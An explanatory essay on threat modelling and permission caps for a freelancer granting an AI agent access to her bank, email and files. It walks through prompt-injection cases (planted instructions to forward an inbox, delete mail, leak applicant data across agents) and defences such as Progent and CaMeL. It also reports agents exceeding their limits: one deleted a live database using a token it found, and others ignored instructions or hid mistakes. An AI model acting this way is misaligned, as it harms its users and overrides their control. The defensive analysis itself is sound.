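Most modern threat modelling follows four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words them like this:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Adam Shostack, a consultant who sells training in threat modeling, developed the wording of the questions between 2006 and 2014. He wants people without technical knowledge to be able to use them, and he says they suit anything from crossing a busy street to planning a major life change.

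People usually answer "what are we working on?" by drawing the system. The drawing can be rough. Shostack advises limiting it to the part under discussion, because people who analyse everything at once end up reopening old decisions. For a private user, that part is the grant on the screen. The designer skipped this step when she imagined the worst outcome, so she overlooked the drive.

Shostack lists four responses to a risk. People can mitigate it by making the harm less likely or less severe, or eliminate it, usually by giving up whatever causes it. They can also transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it. The designer could reasonably accept the risk of paying a $120 invoice twice, and she could eliminate the risk to her drive by refusing the agent access to it.

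Shostack uses "a good job" to mean work that was both effective and efficient. The Manifesto uses "a good enough job" instead, which suits beginners, though Shostack points out that it is hard to say what counts as good enough.

### Diagrams, STRIDE and attack trees

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, which shows where data comes from, how it moves and where it ends up (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*). Its parts are external entities (outside people or systems), processes (which do something with data), data stores, and arrows for the flows between them. Trust boundaries separate parts with different levels of privilege.

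For one of the designer's invoices, the supplier is an external entity and the inbox is a data store. The agent is a process that reads the invoice and sends a payment request to another process at the bank. There is one trust boundary between the supplier and the inbox, since anyone can write to her, and another between the agent and the bank, which acts only on requests with a valid credential. The arrows that cross a boundary need the closest look, because someone with few powers can use them to influence something with many.

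STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft developed, helps people work through the diagram. Its name comes from the initials of six categories of threat.

| Category | Meaning | Example with the designer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger sends an invoice under a regular supplier's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Text in an email makes the agent save a false account number for a supplier |
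| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | The agent's company denies that its software made a payment, and the bank's log shows only the designer's login |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | The agent forwards a client's contract to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Stopping a system from working | Someone floods her inbox until the agent reaches its usage limit and stops paying invoices |
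| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | Someone who can only send her email uses the agent to make a payment |

People can apply STRIDE's six categories to each element of the diagram or to each interaction between elements. Either way, they have to consider dangers they would not have thought of, such as being unable to prove who made a payment. But STRIDE is a list of security threats, and an agent that pays $1,200 on an invoice for $120 doesn't fit comfortably into any of its categories.

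An attack tree starts from one bad result and works backwards to its causes, each of which can have causes of its own. Where branches meet at an OR, any one of them is enough to produce the result. Where they meet at an AND, all of them have to happen. A small tree for "a stranger gets a client's contract" could read:

The contract gets out if the agent's company leaks its copy, or if an instruction reaches the agent, the model obeys it, and the agent can both open the contract and send it out.

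The conditions in the first bracket are Willison's trifecta plus the model's obedience, so the trifecta describes one branch of a larger tree. Removing any one condition closes that branch but not the other, and ruling out the theft requires closing both. Safety engineers draw similar diagrams, called fault trees, for unintended failures, and a user can put accidents and attacks in the same tree.

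### Lists of threats made for agents

Microsoft developed STRIDE for ordinary software. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, thinks such methods need to be extended for AI. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats to agents. One is memory poisoning. In the guide's example, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent program until it stores the rule and books chartered flights for free. The guide also describes the "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. The last row of the STRIDE table shows an example.

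OWASP includes harm without an attacker, which is unusual for a security guide. Its heading "misaligned and deceptive behaviors" includes agents that take forbidden actions because they misinterpret their goal or pursue it at any cost. Much of what users experience as overreach falls under this heading.

OWASP also sorts its threats by simple questions, such as whether the agent works out its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats to consider. The designer could answer both questions from the product's description, so they are a better starting point for her than the full list.

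The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is a shorter option. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present it as a response to real incidents, and their announcement gives an example for six of the ten risks, including the attack on GitHub's connector. It gives none for the other four. One of these is "cascading failures", in which one false signal spreads through a chain of automated steps. Another is that an agent's confident, polished explanation may persuade its user to approve something harmful. More than 100 specialists contributed to the list, according to OWASP (2025).

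*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The method divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up through the software framework and the servers to the marketplace where users encounter agents. The analyst lists the threats in each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In one example, an attacker breaks into the servers and plants false data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next version of the model. The analyst then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans responses, and keeps watching for new threats.

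The search across layers is MAESTRO's main addition, since checking one component at a time can miss such a chain. *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance released for open review in June, has ten layers. Three of them cover governance and accountability, according to the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026). Most of the layers belong to the company that builds or hosts the agent, and a private user cannot inspect or change them.

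Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, first published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents in April 2025. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes the aim as helping professionals think through how such systems can fail. The first version relied largely on interviews and forecasts. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a revision that draws on twelve months of attacks against working agents and adds seven kinds of failure.

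Two of the additions concern add-ons. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's written description, which the model reads, without changing the tool's code. A malicious connector can also override the behaviour of a trusted one. Microsoft reports 336 malicious plugins in the OpenClaw marketplace, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials.

The other five concern the agent itself:

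- Instructions that look like part of the job redirect the agent's goal.
- Something the agent reads early in a session biases its later steps, although no single step looks wrong.
- An agent that operates a screen obeys text hidden in an image or printed too small for people to read.
- One agent claims powers it doesn't have, and another agent believes it.
- The agent reveals which tools it has, or when it asks for approval, which helps an attacker plan.

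The testers often got that last kind of information just by asking. Microsoft wants people to consider whether each failure could happen in their system, under what conditions, and whether anything would detect or prevent it. A private user can do the same with the few failures that apply. For instance, the designer has only one agent, so she can rule out the failure that requires two agents.

### The designer's threat model

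The designer lists what she could lose by granting the access, where outside influence can enter, and where the level of trust changes.

| Part of the model | What she lists |
|---|---|
| Assets | $18,000 in the bank, $5,000 of credit, client files, her email, every account whose password she can reset by email, her clients' trust |
| Entry points | Emails and attachments from anyone, web pages the agent opens, files that other people share with her, add-ons, the agent's memory, her own hurried instructions |
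| Trust boundaries | Between senders and her inbox, between the text the agent reads and the instructions it should follow, between her accounts and the agent company's servers, between the agent and the bank |

The boundary between text and instructions is the weakest. The boundary at the bank is weaker than it looks, because a valid credential doesn't show what the user asked for.

She then draws a tree for the result "money leaves the account against her wishes". Any one of these four branches is enough:

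- An outsider gets the agent to pay them. This requires all of the following:
  - a planted instruction or fake invoice reaches the agent
  - the model acts on it
  - the agent can pay an account that she hasn't approved
- An outsider gets into the bank account through her inbox. This requires all of the following:
  - the outsider asks the bank to reset her password
  - the outsider sees the reset message, either because the agent passes it on or because they have taken over the agent
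  - the bank asks for no further proof of identity, or the outsider has that proof too
- An outsider steals the credential that the agent uses. This requires both of the following:
  - the agent's company or an add-on leaks it
  - it allows payments and works for whoever holds it
- The agent pays wrongly with no attacker involved. This requires both of the following:
  - it misreads an amount, pays an invoice twice, settles a bill she is disputing or buys something she didn't ask for
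  - nobody notices before the payment goes through

The password-reset route that *Agentic Email* warned about leads to the designer's bank account only if the bank accepts an emailed reset with no further proof. She can ask her bank about this in a few minutes. If the bank also requires a code from her phone, the agent's access to her inbox isn't enough. Such a code would have protected Brandon Wang less, because his agent could read his text messages. The designer should ask the same question about her other accounts, since a shop that has saved her card may have weaker checks than her bank.

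The tree also helps her see what a precaution would achieve. Allowing the agent to pay only suppliers she had listed would close the branch with the fake invoice from a stranger. But an outsider who had reset her bank password could still log in and pay anyone without the agent. The list also would not prevent the agent from paying the right supplier ten times too much.

After drawing the tree and checking the diagram against STRIDE and the lists for agents, the designer can add these to the two outcomes she first thought of:

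- a takeover of her bank account, or of another account, through a password reset
- theft of the agent's credential from its company or an add-on, even if the agent itself never makes a mistake
- payment of a disputed bill, or an unrequested purchase
- a false account number in the agent's memory that redirects later payments
- copying of her clients' files
- a disputed payment that the records attribute to her
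- unpaid invoices because the agent has stopped working

Counting her access had already led her to consider the client files and the password resets, but it gave her no reason to think about the stolen credential, the disputed bill or the unpaid invoices.

She still has to decide what to do about each item. For most, she needs to limit what the agent can do or have someone else bear the loss. She can check her work by making sure every branch of the tree has an answer, even if the answer is that she accepts the risk.

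### How well people find threats

A beginner's threat model would probably be less complete than this invented one, so it matters how many threats real people find. Researchers judge the results by precision, the share of the threats someone lists that are correct; recall, the share of the real threats they find; and productivity, the number of correct threats they find in a given time. Recall matters most to the designer, whose original answer was accurate but incomplete.

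Mbaka and Tuma asked 45 master's students in computer science to analyse a home monitoring system with STRIDE. About a fifth had a background in cyber-security, and most were new to such methods. Some worked through a diagram of the system element by element, and others interaction by interaction. The researchers found no significant difference in precision or productivity between the two approaches, but couldn't show that they were equivalent. They didn't test recall. The earlier experiment they were repeating had found a significant difference in recall, so the way people go through a diagram may affect how many threats they miss.

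In both groups, the students reported fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four types. The system may have had fewer of them. But if the students overlooked them, that is a concern for people who use agents, because an agent's actions are hard to tell apart from its user's, and prompt injection is largely a way for an attacker to use the agent's privileges.

A longer list of threats can be misleading. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two teams in an industrial case study. A team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, while a team using eSTRIDE, a variant designed to produce fewer, documented 13. Neither team recorded a threat that was wrong, but for 15 of the 27, the STRIDE team hadn't given enough information, such as how an attack would happen or which weakness it would exploit. That left the STRIDE team with 12 usable threats and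 the eSTRIDE team with 13. One team per method is too few to show which method is better, but the result is a good reason for the designer to write out how each loss would happen, as she did in the tree.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites two earlier studies in which people performed better with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are descriptions of how someone might abuse a system. But such advantages don't always hold when an experiment is repeated. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which a visual method helped people identify more threats than a text-based one. When researchers repeated it with students, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and controls, as *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) also notes.

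Experienced people seem to do threat modeling well. In a case study that Mbaka and Tuma cite, 25 practitioners produced very accurate results with a method adapted from military planning. That is encouraging for companies, but a freelance designer can infer little from it about how well she would do.

These studies suggest that structured methods usually lead people to real threats, but they provide much weaker evidence that people find most of the threats. They also compare formal methods only with each other, so they can't show how much a designer gains over a minute of unaided thought. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* reports that practitioners in earlier research agreed that threat analysis makes products more secure, but their opinion is not a measurement of the benefit.

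### Time, unpredictability and change

One objection is that threat modelling takes time and skill that most users don't have. In interviews that Mbaka and Tuma summarise, software teams valued STRIDE but found that it took a lot of manual work and expertise their developers lacked. Even drawing the data flow diagram is hard, which is partly why *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* gave its participants a finished one. OWASP also acknowledges that formal methods can put newcomers off.

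A private user also lacks the information needed for a threat model. The GitHub playbook agentic-threat-modeling sets out a ten-phase process based on MAESTRO and OWASP's guidance. It requires an inventory of the system's components, their technology and their connections, as well as the level of access to the source code. The designer knows none of this about a commercial agent. She can only draw the agent and its company as a single box and assume that anything she puts into it might leak.

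Another objection is that nobody can list everything an agent might do. Huang says traditional methods work poorly for agents because agents' independent decisions are hard to anticipate. OWASP notes that an agent can combine permitted tools in unexpected ways, for example by fetching sensitive data with one tool and putting it in a response other people can see. Someone who checked each tool separately might have approved them all.

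Microsoft's experience supports this objection. A year of testing confirmed some of the predictions behind its first taxonomy, disproved others and exposed failures its specialists hadn't anticipated, so an amateur working alone will surely miss some too.

The best reply is that a tree starts from losses, which are far fewer than the possible actions. However strangely the agent combines its tools, the designer's money can leave only through her bank account, her card or another account that can charge her. Without predicting the agent's every step, she can ask who can send money out through each of these. This works less well for harm to her reputation, which could come from almost anything the agent writes. It also doesn't help with an asset she forgot to list.

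Threat models also go out of date. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) complain that companies already use agents without corresponding threat models. Both authors have an interest in promoting the method, but the methods themselves have clearly changed quickly. MAESTRO gained three layers in sixteen months, and Microsoft added its seven failures in fourteen. A tool can also change after its user has approved it. Microsoft advises companies to fix the version of every external tool description and monitor it for changes, but a private user of a commercial product may have no way to do this.

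The designer can at least revisit her threat model when she knows something has changed, such as when she installs an add-on, grants a new permission or moves her savings into the connected account. This takes little effort if the threat model is half a page long.

A threat model can be short. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* says getting started "can be as simple as asking those four questions", and the GitHub playbook offers a 30-minute "minimum viable threat model" as well as its ten phases. Neither provides evidence of how much a short version misses. For one person with one agent, half an hour should be enough to sketch the connected accounts, pick the two or three losses that would hurt most and draw a small tree for each.

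The playbook can also run as an agent that interviews the user and writes the threat model. This sends the user's answers to Anthropic, whose model runs the agent. Unofficial copies may also contain altered instructions, according to the playbook. The designer would be safer using pen and paper. If she uses the agent, she could at least leave out her account details and her clients' names.

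## The view that permissions should cap the loss

The designer identified nine bad outcomes in her first answer and her threat model, but she may still have missed one. On the fourth view, she doesn't need a complete list. If the agent can spend at most $1,500, its spending can't cost her more than that, whether the loss comes from a fake invoice, a misread amount or something nobody has thought of.

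The idea is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do.

### The maximum loss

Even under least privilege, where an agent gets only the access its job requires, the owner may stand to lose more than they can afford. An agent that manages someone's savings, for example, needs access to the savings. The owner therefore also has to work out the most that could be lost through everything the agent is permitted to do, and give it a smaller job if that is too much.

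The bearable-loss rule used P, the set of outcomes that the person regards as realistic. Let A be the set of all outcomes that the scope allows. The maximum loss is

M = max L(o), taken over every outcome o in A,

and the person grants the access if M ≤ B, the largest loss they could bear. People who judge badly what is realistic are still safe under this rule, as long as they know what the scope allows. They can also add up the money caps on several grants and check that they could bear the total.

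A cap has to hold even when the agent misbehaves, so telling the agent to spend no more than $1,500 doesn't count. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly while writing software. In 38 of them, the agent ignored an instruction from its user. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's input during a long session.

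### What each control caps

A prepaid card caps the loss at its balance, while a monthly limit caps only what can be spent each month, so the total loss depends on how soon the owner notices. Either limit can still let a wrong payment through. An agent that pays $1,200 on an invoice for $120 stays within a monthly limit of $1,500, so a second limit on each payment, perhaps $300, is worth having if the card issuer offers one.

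A list of allowed payees limits who can receive money, but not how much they receive or how often. The list gives no protection if the agent can add names to it.

Read-only access stops the agent from changing or deleting anything through that connection, but whatever it can read can still leak. A narrow scope limits the data and actions the agent can reach, for example to one folder instead of a whole drive, but everything in that folder is as exposed as before.

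A separate account limits the agent to what its user puts there or shares with it. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns companies that an agent without its own managed identity and narrowly defined role may read or change sensitive data that nobody meant it to reach. A private user can do something similar with a second email address or a new cloud account, but the separation fails if the user forwards a confidential message to the new address.

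An isolated workspace, or sandbox, keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the computer. Agents need this isolation, since 42 percent of the cases that Zhong and colleagues assessed for impact involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. But 41 reports described sandboxes that were poorly suited to the job. Some blocked legitimate work, such as testing a program. The software then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed people to turn the sandbox off. In other cases the sandbox stayed on, but the agent deleted files or leaked passwords that were inside it.

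Version history and backups limit the loss of files to the work done since the last saved copy, provided the agent can't delete the copies too. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was recoverable, 40 percent involved permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to fix. These figures show that many people had no good copy to restore, but not how often agents destroy files, because people are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps.

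The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also saves intermediate versions, so the agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS. But undoing a change can't take back a secret that has already leaked.

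Expiry and revocation limit how long the agent has access. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and keeping privileges low over time. An agent might have a good reason each time it opens its user's tax folder in April, but still have access in October, when it no longer needs it. Ending access doesn't recover money already spent or data already copied.

### Why permissions are broader than the task

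*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) acknowledges that people rarely achieve least privilege in practice. One reason is that users can choose only from the scopes a service offers. Gmail has 79 operations but only ten scopes, according to *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025). On Slack, a workplace chat service, the standard permission to send messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, so a user can't restrict an agent to messaging one colleague. But with finer choices, people could face a long series of detailed requests and might start approving them unread.

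Scope names can also mislead. In Outlook, for instance, "Mail.Read" looks like a part of "Mail.ReadWrite", but Zhu and colleagues found that it isn't.

Companies sometimes request more access than their product needs. When Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions requested by connectors for ChatGPT and Claude with the connectors' features, they found six that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, although its features needed scopes covering only 32. The extra access let it change and delete emails, while the interface advertised read-only features. Claude's Gmail connector requested nothing extra, but Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files. The companies may have changed these requests since the paper appeared in December 2025.

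*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that the official guidance for MCP connectors recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. Developers are tempted to give an agent many tools and broad credentials at the start because it is useful for handling unexpected tasks, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

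An agent with only a few tools may still have a lot of freedom in how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three popular kits for building agents, including one from the payment company Stripe. By default, all three limited which tools the agent had but didn't authorise each call based on its actual inputs, such as the payee and amount. Agents don't reliably restrain themselves either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test in which six of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases.

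### Rules checked outside the model

Several research systems put a check between the model and its tools. The check is ordinary software, so a planted instruction can't override it. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the check compares each tool call with a list of rules about tools and their inputs. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email.

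1. A model reads the request and writes the first rules, which allow only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list calls for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack. The model proposes new rules for reading email and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient, and the change takes effect automatically.
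4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the check blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack, as the user wanted.

An attacker might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a logic program to compare each new set of rules with the old one. Someone must approve any change that allows something the old rules didn't, while other changes take effect without approval.

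Only 6 percent of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests needed approval. Users can also set rules that apply to every task, although they may not decide much in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

MiniScope works with the scopes that services already offer. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the smallest set of permissions that covers it. Let x(s) be 1 if it selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(s) be the number of operations that s allows. MiniScope minimises

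Σ cost(s) · x(s), summed over all available scopes,

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. The user approves any that are new. MiniScope then checks each call before attaching the user's real credential, which the agent never sees. Permissions end with the session unless the user chooses to keep them.

This can expose an attack before it does any harm. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user tells the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted request to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user for permission to delete email, which shouldn't be necessary for a reply.

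The checks added only 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took. But MiniScope gives no protection within a scope that the user has granted, so an agent allowed to send email can send it to anyone.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the designer asks such an agent to pay the printer's latest invoice. A privileged model sees her request but not her emails, and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A quarantined model with no tools reads the invoice and returns the two values. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against security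 policies and allows or blocks the call.

Text in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the program is written before any model reads the invoice. The text can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's account number, which is why the labels are necessary. A policy could require the account number to come from the designer's own list of suppliers.

CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it starts, and can send it back to the privileged model for repair. One of their policies, put into words, is

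always: if the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data.

This would protect the designer from fake invoices, but it would also block the real ones, since their amounts arrive by email too. She would have to confirm or type in every amount herself.

The separation can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated an instruction planted in the applicant database as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

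### Protection and lost usefulness

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped. Shi and colleagues tested their own system, Progent, on AgentDojo, a standard test set of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with instructions planted in the data. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and let the agent complete about as many tasks as before, even though the researchers had it approve every new permission automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded.

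Those tests used GPT-4o, a large commercial model. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran the same benchmark on 15 freely available models, 13 of them small enough for agents that run on a user's own device. They also tested their own design, CapLite, which commits to every action that changes something before it reads any outside data. Each recipient, amount and destination must match a value stated in the user's request.

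| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 |

Progent stopped about 71 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but lost roughly a quarter of the completed tasks. CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks but lost more than half of the tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the attacks Progent missed to bad rules written by the models, and the tasks CaMeL lost to model-written programs that failed to run.

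CapLite doesn't rely on the model for security, but its guarantee is narrow. It doesn't prevent attacks that only put false words into the agent's final answer, and the test excluded those attacks. It also doesn't restrict the wording of messages. If the designer asked it to pay "the printer's invoice" without giving the amount, it would have to ask her for the amount, which appears only in the email, so she would be doing much of the work herself.

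In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests with several agents, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without the CaMeL defense, 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately, and none with the repaired version. Agents completed fewer tasks with the repaired version, but the drop tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest, so better models should reduce it.

The controls may also work much better for some kinds of agent than for others. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that type commands into a computer. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut task success by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. They caution that other adaptations might do better. Commands are probably harder to restrict than a payment tool with separate fields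 for payee and amount. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that couldn't delete a file with one command and used another instead.

Attackers can also exploit actions the agent is allowed to take. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested 90 cases in which planted text gave the agent false information about a decision it already had to make. In one, a buyer claimed a refund of $1,074.99 when the shop's records authorised $899.99. Without a defence, 17.0 percent of such attacks succeeded. A defence that checked tool calls against a policy reduced this only to 15.4 percent, because actions such as issuing a refund were part of the job. A spending cap doesn't prevent this kind of fraud either, but it limits the total loss.

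### Signed payment mandates

A card cap limits how much an agent can spend but isn't tied to the task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The user may have authorised the agent to use the shop weeks earlier, so its token still works at the checkout, and the shop has no record of the instruction not to buy.

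Luitel proposes a signed payment mandate that would carry the user's instruction to the shop. The agent's company would turn the request into limits that software can check, such as "no purchase", and the user would approve them. The company would then sign the mandate, which ties those limits to the user, the agent and the task. At checkout, the shop would verify the signature and refuse any purchase outside the limits. Each company would keep a record that nobody could alter unnoticed.

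Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does part of this. According to Luitel, it creates records that can show what limits the user approved and what information each company received. But as of August 2026, it didn't settle who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone would retrieve them. The recorded limits cap the loss only if the shop or payment service checks them and refuses any payment that exceeds them, so a user who wants a firm limit today still needs one on the card or account.

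### The designer's new grant

The designer returns to the setup screen and changes every part of the request.

| Access | Original request | New grant |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Full access to $18,000 | None |
| Card | Her own card, with a $5,000 limit | A separate card, capped at $1,500 a month |
| Email | Full access | Reading and drafting, but no sending or deleting |
| Cloud drive | All client files | One shared folder for invoices, with version history |

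Under the original request, the agent could have spent $18,000 + $5,000 = $23,000 in an afternoon. With the new card, it can spend at most $1,500 in a calendar month, about a fifteenth as much. Her usual invoices come to $1,200, which leaves $300 for a busy month.

However, the cap renews every month. A thief who spends $1,500 on 31 October and another $1,500 on 1 November takes $3,000 in two days. If she checks the card every week and cancels it at the first wrong payment, the most she can lose is $3,000, because a week never spans more than two calendar months. If she never checks, the loss could reach $18,000 in a year, as much as she has in the bank now. A prepaid card that she tops up by hand would make her look at the balance.

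The card issuer enforces the cap no matter who has the card details, so the cap also limits the loss from the stolen credential in her threat model. Some suppliers may accept only bank transfers. She can pay those suppliers herself, or let the agent use a second bank account that never holds more than $1,500 and has no overdraft.

The shared folder contains only invoices, so the agent can't damage or copy the client files on her drive. She should keep another copy of the folder somewhere the agent can't reach, because her drive keeps deleted files for only 30 days and the agent may not report a mistake. In 68 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

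The email permission takes more care. The agent can no longer move messages into folders, but it can give her a list of the ones that need an answer. Saving a draft requires write access to the mailbox, and an email service might combine drafting and sending in a single permission. If so, only the agent's own software would stop it from sending, which is a weaker limit than one the email service enforces.

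None of these changes caps what could leak from her inbox. The agent can still read every message, including clients' letters and any contracts attached to them. Even a $1 limit on the card wouldn't reduce the number of messages a stranger could copy. She also can't put a maximum on the harm, since after one leaked contract she might only have to apologize, or she might lose her largest client.

Inbox access can also undermine the spending cap, because read-only access includes password-reset messages. A stranger who gets hold of those messages could still reach the $18,000 and the old card's $5,000, unless her bank and the shops that have saved the old card ask for further proof of identity. The new card's $1,500 brings her possible loss to $24,500 in one month, more than under the original request.

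She can prevent this by having her bank and the shops send reset messages to a second mailbox that the agent can't read. That takes perhaps an hour, and she keeps all of the agent's help. To protect the clients' letters as well, she would have to restrict the agent to a mailbox for invoices and give up its help with the rest of her email. Otherwise she would have to accept a risk that falls partly on her clients.

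## Whether people can name the failures that occur

The bearable-loss rule protects the designer only if the outcomes she considers realistic include the ones that happen. Even setting a cap takes some foresight, because someone has to notice which accounts need one.

Six incidents from 2026 give a rough check on how far people can rely on their own foresight.

| Case | What the owner had set up | What a careful owner would probably have named | What happened |
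|---|---|---|---|
| Email, February | An agent to manage her inbox, with orders to confirm before acting | A useful email deleted because she approved it in a hurry | The agent deleted her email without asking |
| Software company, April | A coding agent working on a test system | A broken test system | The agent deleted the live database |
| Personal assistant, August | Access to a Google account, later withdrawn | Private email exposed while the account was connected | The assistant summarised her email three hours after she disconnected it |
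| Two bots, October | One bot with access to his bank account, another with access to his company's Slack | Wrong figures in a financial summary | Colleagues could read his personal finances for about two hours |
| Lecture notes, November | An agent to update page numbers | Wrong page numbers | The agent deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes |
| Phone assistant, November | A general-purpose agent on her own phone | An unwanted purchase or booking | The agent reminded her to answer a private message in an app she hadn't connected |

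The third column is a generous guess, because people who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. These cases became public because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen.

Most of the losses are ordinary. People know that files can vanish and that private messages can leak, but the owners seem to have lacked a reason to connect these losses with the particular agent and the job it was doing.

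### Access that the owner didn't know about

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine job on a test system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the job. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

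Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete a database. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was the broadest type Railway issues and covered everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no way to narrow a token. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the work required.

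Railway later recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the company also keeps offsite backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Only Railway could reverse the loss, and for more than 30 hours Crane couldn't find out whether that was possible. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that users can undo them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statement.

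Crane and Abdelwahab both print the command, which went to Railway and deleted one volume, but later retellings have changed the story. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent used an Amazon key and then searched for the backups to delete them too. The difference matters for learning from the case because any owner can ask whether the permission that deletes the data also deletes the backups, while few could predict that an agent would search for them.

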